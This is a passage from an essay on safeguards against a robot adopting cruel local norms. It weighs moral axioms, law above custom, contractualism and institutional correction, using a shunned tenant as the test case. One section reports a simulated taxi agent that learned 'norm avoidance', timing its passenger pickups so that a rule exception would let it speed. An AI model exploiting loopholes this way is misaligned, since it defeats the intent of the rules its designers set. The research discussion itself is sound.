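One of the added rules nearly covers the tenant's case. It classes banishing someone for being disabled as discriminatory. The robot couldn't apply this rule if the neighbours never gave a reason for the shunning. It would need another rule, perhaps that shunning someone who has done nothing wrong is unfair, and whoever wrote that rule would already have decided the case.

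The parcels are an easier case than the greeting. If the delivery company agreed to bring them, the robot can prove that withholding them would break an agreement. Greeting the tenant would at most fall under the duty to help, where the program nearly always failed. The robot might therefore deliver his parcels every day without ever greeting him.

If the robot knew how smoke spreads and how much risk counts as harm, it could prove that it shouldn't prop the fire door open.

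One objection is that people also have to choose the axioms and could choose badly. Olson replies that a few abstract axioms depend less on a particular society's outlook than thousands of specific judgments do. He adds that the people who write the axioms should imagine themselves behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where nobody knows what position they will hold in society. He isn't sure that this fully answers the objection, and it doesn't seem to, because a slave-owner could sincerely accept "do not harm people" while denying that the axiom covers slaves.

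A more practical defence is that the public can read seven axioms and argue about them, which it can't do with all the judgments behind Delphi. But the program's background rules also contain moral choices, such as what counts as discrimination, and there are many more of these rules than axioms to inspect.

People also disagree about what harm is, so a fixed axiom can block a change that a community has good reasons to make. Suppose a country accepts assisted dying after a long debate. A robot whose background rules class every killing as harm would reject the new norm, however good the arguments for it. Surgery is a simpler case, since a surgeon cuts people. Olson suggests that the axioms might supply reasons for and against an act and leave the final judgment to a human. The human could then approve surgery, but this wouldn't help the tenant if the human were one of his neighbours.

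### Ranking law above custom

A robot could be designed to follow local customs only where they are lawful. This works well for the fire door if regulations require residents to keep it shut. It would also have made Tesla's cars stop at stop signs, whatever other drivers did. It would protect the tenant less, because the law may forbid people to interfere with his post or to discriminate against him on certain grounds, but it rarely requires anyone to greet him.

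Laws can also be worse than customs. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required Americans, if officials called on them, to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. In some northern towns the custom was to hide those people, and a machine that ranked law above custom would have helped to catch them. Ranking constitutional law above ordinary law would not have helped, because the US Constitution at the time also required the return of people who had escaped.

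*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a way to make a learning agent give norms priority over its task. For each action $a$ in situation $s$, the agent learns two values. $Q_V(s,a)$ is zero if the agent expects no norm violations and becomes more negative as it expects more. $Q_R(s,a)$ is the reward it expects. The agent first keeps only the actions with the highest $Q_V$, then picks the one with the highest $Q_R$.

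Suppose one action would earn 10 points with no violations, another 15 with 0.2 expected violations, and a third 20 with one violation. The agent takes the 10 points. Alcaraz also describes a more lenient version with a margin of tolerance. With a margin of 0.3, the agent would take the 15 points.

One safeguard uses models of the people and organisations concerned to produce arguments about whether a norm applies. In one test, a simulated taxi drove around a grid of 100 squares, and one norm forbade it to stop on the road. The taxi company's model supplied the argument that taxis may stop to pick up passengers. The law enforcement model supplied the counterargument that this exception doesn't hold when there is a parking space nearby. If two arguments defeat each other, a ranking of the parties can decide between them, so a designer could rank law enforcement first.

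The taxi learned to do its job without violations, but in one version it also learned to exploit an exception. The rules allowed it to speed in the evening with a passenger on board, so it waited until evening to collect its passenger. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and tested remedies for it in six small decision problems. An agent that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one problem, and an agent that prioritised avoiding violations did so in four. The best remedy also made the agent estimate how much each action would lead to norm avoidance, and it succeeded in all six.

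This method makes an agent obey its norms more reliably but doesn't improve the norms. Alcaraz notes that agents in such systems follow norms without re-evaluating them. If "do not deliver to the tenant" were on the robot's list, no reward for delivering his parcels could outweigh it. A designer could build a model of the tenant to represent his interests, but the residents' models might rank above it. The pipeline can also learn exceptions to norms from records of behaviour, and in this building it would probably learn that residents should be polite to everyone except the tenant.

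A human operator can switch individual norms on or off, which would protect the tenant if the operator noticed the problem. A designer could also have the robot minimise breaches of law first, then minimise breaches of custom, and then maximise reward. That robot would deliver the parcels if withholding them breached a contract, because the custom of shunning ranks below law.

### Asking whether everyone could accept the rule

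Universalisation means considering what would happen if everyone acted in the same way for the same reasons. Kim and colleagues' generalisation test is one version, and it correctly rules out propping open a fire door. A resident who props one open to save effort relies on the building's other fire doors to hold back smoke. If everyone did the same with every door, she would lose that protection.

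Shunning the tenant passes this test, because a resident shuns him to stay on good terms with her neighbours, and that works best when everybody does it. To rule it out, we need to ask Kant's further question, whether she could want everyone to act this way. She might hesitate if she thought the neighbours could turn on her next. But a popular resident might feel safe enough to accept the risk, unless she had to choose from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

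The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism handles the case better. It holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Applying this means comparing individuals' objections one by one instead of adding them up. Suppose that greeting the tenant would cause each of 20 neighbours 1 unit of discomfort, and that being shunned causes him 10. Adding up the discomfort favours the neighbours by 20 to 10, but comparing individuals favours the tenant by 10 to 1, however many neighbours there are.

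The neighbours could reply that nobody could reasonably reject the principle that people should be free to choose whom they talk to. This is a good point, and it probably means that no single resident has to be friends with him. But the residents also punish anyone who greets him, and the same principle counts against that.

A robot would find this test hard to run because it has to predict how an act affects each person and judge which objections are reasonable. If it learned what is reasonable from the neighbours, it would learn that the tenant has no right to complain. It would have to learn what is reasonable from another source, and someone would have to choose that source.

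### Leaving correction to institutions

The robot could instead follow an institution whose rulings the group can change, such as an elected committee or a jury of residents. It would ask the institution about doubtful norms and change its behaviour when the rulings changed. This handles legitimate changes in norms better than fixed axioms do, because nobody has to rewrite the robot's principles if a community decides to accept assisted dying or to walk on the left.

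An institution could also help the tenant, depending on its procedures. If it has to state general rules and give reasons, as Hadfield and Weingast recommend, the residents can't just tell the robot to ignore one man. They have to say what conduct deserves shunning, and he can answer that he hasn't done it. A secret ballot might also reveal that most residents never wanted to shun him.

If most of them do want to, they can elect a committee that agrees with them. The tenant then needs a higher authority to appeal to, or rights that the committee can't vote away. Pennsylvania's constitutional convention was itself a way to change the rules, but it denied the vote to Black men, who had the most reason to correct that decision and could no longer vote to do so. They regained the vote in 1870, more than thirty years later, through an amendment to the federal Constitution.

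The stairs and the coffee break raise few problems for any of these safeguards, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | Keeping right on the stairs | Coffee at ten | The fire door | Shunning the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral axioms | Allow the custom | Nothing to check | Forbid propping it open, given facts about smoke | Protect his parcels, probably not greetings |
| Law above custom | Allows the custom | Nothing to check | Forbids propping it open where regulations do | Protects him only on certain grounds |
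| Acceptability to everyone | Supports the custom | Requires no break | Forbids propping it open | Forbids it, if the robot judges objections fairly |
| Changeable institution | Can switch sides | Can leave people free | Can order it shut | Depends on procedures and rights of appeal |

### Evidence beyond small tests

The programs by Olson and Alcaraz worked in tests on 109 prepared acts, simulated taxi rides and small decision problems, but neither was tested in a robot among people. Delphi's hybrid version is a larger test of adding moral rules to learned judgments, and its results were mixed.

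Laws and changeable institutions have a much longer record, but only among people, who sometimes refuse to follow them. Some juries in the northern United States would not convict people who had helped others escape slavery. A society whose machines always obeyed the law would have less of this protection against unjust laws, so we can't infer from that record how well these safeguards would work for machines.

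A more informative experiment would put a robot into a simulated community with several harmless norms and one cruel one, without telling the safeguards' designers which norms to expect. The experimenters could then count how often each safeguard blocked the cruel norm and how often it blocked a harmless one. They should also include a norm that changes for good reasons halfway through, since a robot that rejected every unfamiliar norm would otherwise look safer than it is.
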